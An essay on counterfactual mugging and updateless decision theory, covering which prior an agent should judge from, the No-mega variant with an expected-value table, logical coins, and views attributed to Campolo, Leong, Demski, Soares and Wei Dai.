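The calculation in favour of paying Omega assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where those probabilities come from. Someone who hears about the game in advance has a credence of one half that the coin will land heads, but the person Omega is asking for money does not, so she has to use the probability from an earlier point of view.

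Campolo argues that the problem doesn't specify whether to judge the choice from before or after the information arrived. If you draw the problem as a tree, you can work out the best policy "from the start", but you have to decide what the start represents. It could be when you make the decision, when you became conscious, the first thing you remember, or the beginning of the universe, since the universe we observe might itself be one result of a random process, like a coin toss.

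Whether a choice is judged from before or after the information arrived can matter a lot, as a variation from the forum thread *counterfactual mugging* shows. A commenter imagines a second predictor, No-mega, who gives you $10,000 if you would have *refused* to pay Omega. A magic box contains one of the two predictors, and you know the probability that it is No-mega.

Suppose that on Monday you know only that the probability is 1/2. On Tuesday you learn that Omega is in the box. On Wednesday Omega tells you that the coin landed tails and asks for $100.

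| Beliefs used | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Monday's | $2,475 | $5,000 |
| Tuesday's | $4,950 | $0 |
| Wednesday's | −$100 | $0 |

You should refuse by Monday's beliefs, pay by Tuesday's and refuse by Wednesday's. A supporter of updateless choice who says that you should ignore Wednesday's news has to explain why you may use Tuesday's. If you may not, then before you can answer Omega you have to consider what No-mega would have done, although you already know that No-mega isn't there. (By Monday's beliefs, paying is better only if the chance of No-mega is below about 1/3.)

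Judging the choice from an even earlier point doesn't obviously help. You may once have thought other predictors possible, some who would have rewarded people who pay and others who would have rewarded people who refuse. Their effects might cancel out, but we would need your earlier credences to know.

Omega could use the thousandth digit of pi instead of a coin, and ask for $100 if the digit is odd. A person who had never worked out the digit could treat odd and even as equally likely beforehand, and would then favour paying. For someone who already knew that the digit was odd, paying was never worth anything. To find an earlier point of view that favours paying, she would have to imagine knowing less mathematics than she has at any time since hearing of the game, and there are many ways to imagine that.

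Leong suggests that an ideal agent would be updateless from the beginning of time. People aren't born knowing about updateless choice, so he would treat the decisions they made before they learned of it as independent of their policy. This deals with those early decisions, but it leaves open which credences an agent should have used from the start.

Another difficulty, raised by Demski and Garrabrant, is that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self could foresee every situation the later self might face. An agent who has given some probability to every possibility can make a complete plan. But a real agent sometimes thinks of possibilities that had never occurred to her, and then she has no earlier credences in them on which to base her choice.

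Campolo also asks why we should distinguish policies from acts. Choosing a policy is itself something an agent does at a particular time, and she might later choose a different one. We could introduce a higher-level policy for changing policies, but we would have to ask the same question about that policy.

### How much of an agent's past has to come with her?

Separating an agent from the part of her that decides can limit how much history goes into the description. Nate Soares distinguishes a person, with everything she has learned, from her decision algorithm, which is much smaller. In his example, a predictor weaker than Omega can't foresee what picture you would draw on a blank page, because that depends on many details about you. But it can easily work out whether you would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because your decision algorithm deals with a simple, abstract version of the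 problem.

If Soares is right, a predictor can be accurate without knowing most of your history, and we can often leave that history out of the description. But someone has to decide what to keep. If Ben's weighted coin and Ana's fair one are both described as "a coin that landed tails", an updateless algorithm will lack information it needs. Soares also allows that when people are still struggling to decide between theories, much more about them affects the choice, including the arguments they have just heard. A short description may then omit what determines their choice.

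Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, later described several problems he had been trying to solve before he mostly stopped working on decision theory. As far as he knew, nobody had definitively solved any of them. One is how people should reason about the correlations between their own decisions and other agents' decisions. His theory represents these correlations as well-defined mathematical problems, but people can't do this for themselves. Another is how to define suppositions about what an algorithm would output, and whether that definition leads to reasonable choices within the theory.

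Demski favours updateless choice more than Dai now seems to, but he acknowledges that it requires more information about the agent. CDT and EDT need only the agent's present state, which for CDT includes her beliefs about causes. Updateless choice also needs her *prior*, the credences she had before the observations arrived. Demski suggests that her present state could include this prior alongside her current credences. Her present state would then be enough to describe the problem, but only because it included a record of what she used to believe.

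Demski also thinks some updating may be legitimate. In his view, decisions are the work of a single agent because they share a purpose. An agent who cares equally about what happens on heads and on tails has a reason to pay Omega, because each response serves the same purpose. But an agent might care only about the world that turns out to be real. For her, learning how the coin landed is partly learning what to care about, and Demski would allow her to refuse to pay.

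He proposes, in what he admits is an incomplete account, representing the agent as uncertain about what matters and looking for policies that are acceptable from every point of view she takes seriously. She updates on everything, as CDT and EDT agents do, if every fact bears on what she should care about, and she is fully updateless if none does. The proposal replaces the question of when her prior should date from with a question about her values, which people may find just as hard to answer. Someone who would pay if Omega asked her before telling her the result, but who wants to keep her money afterwards, may not know whether she has changed her mind about what matters or only about what is true.
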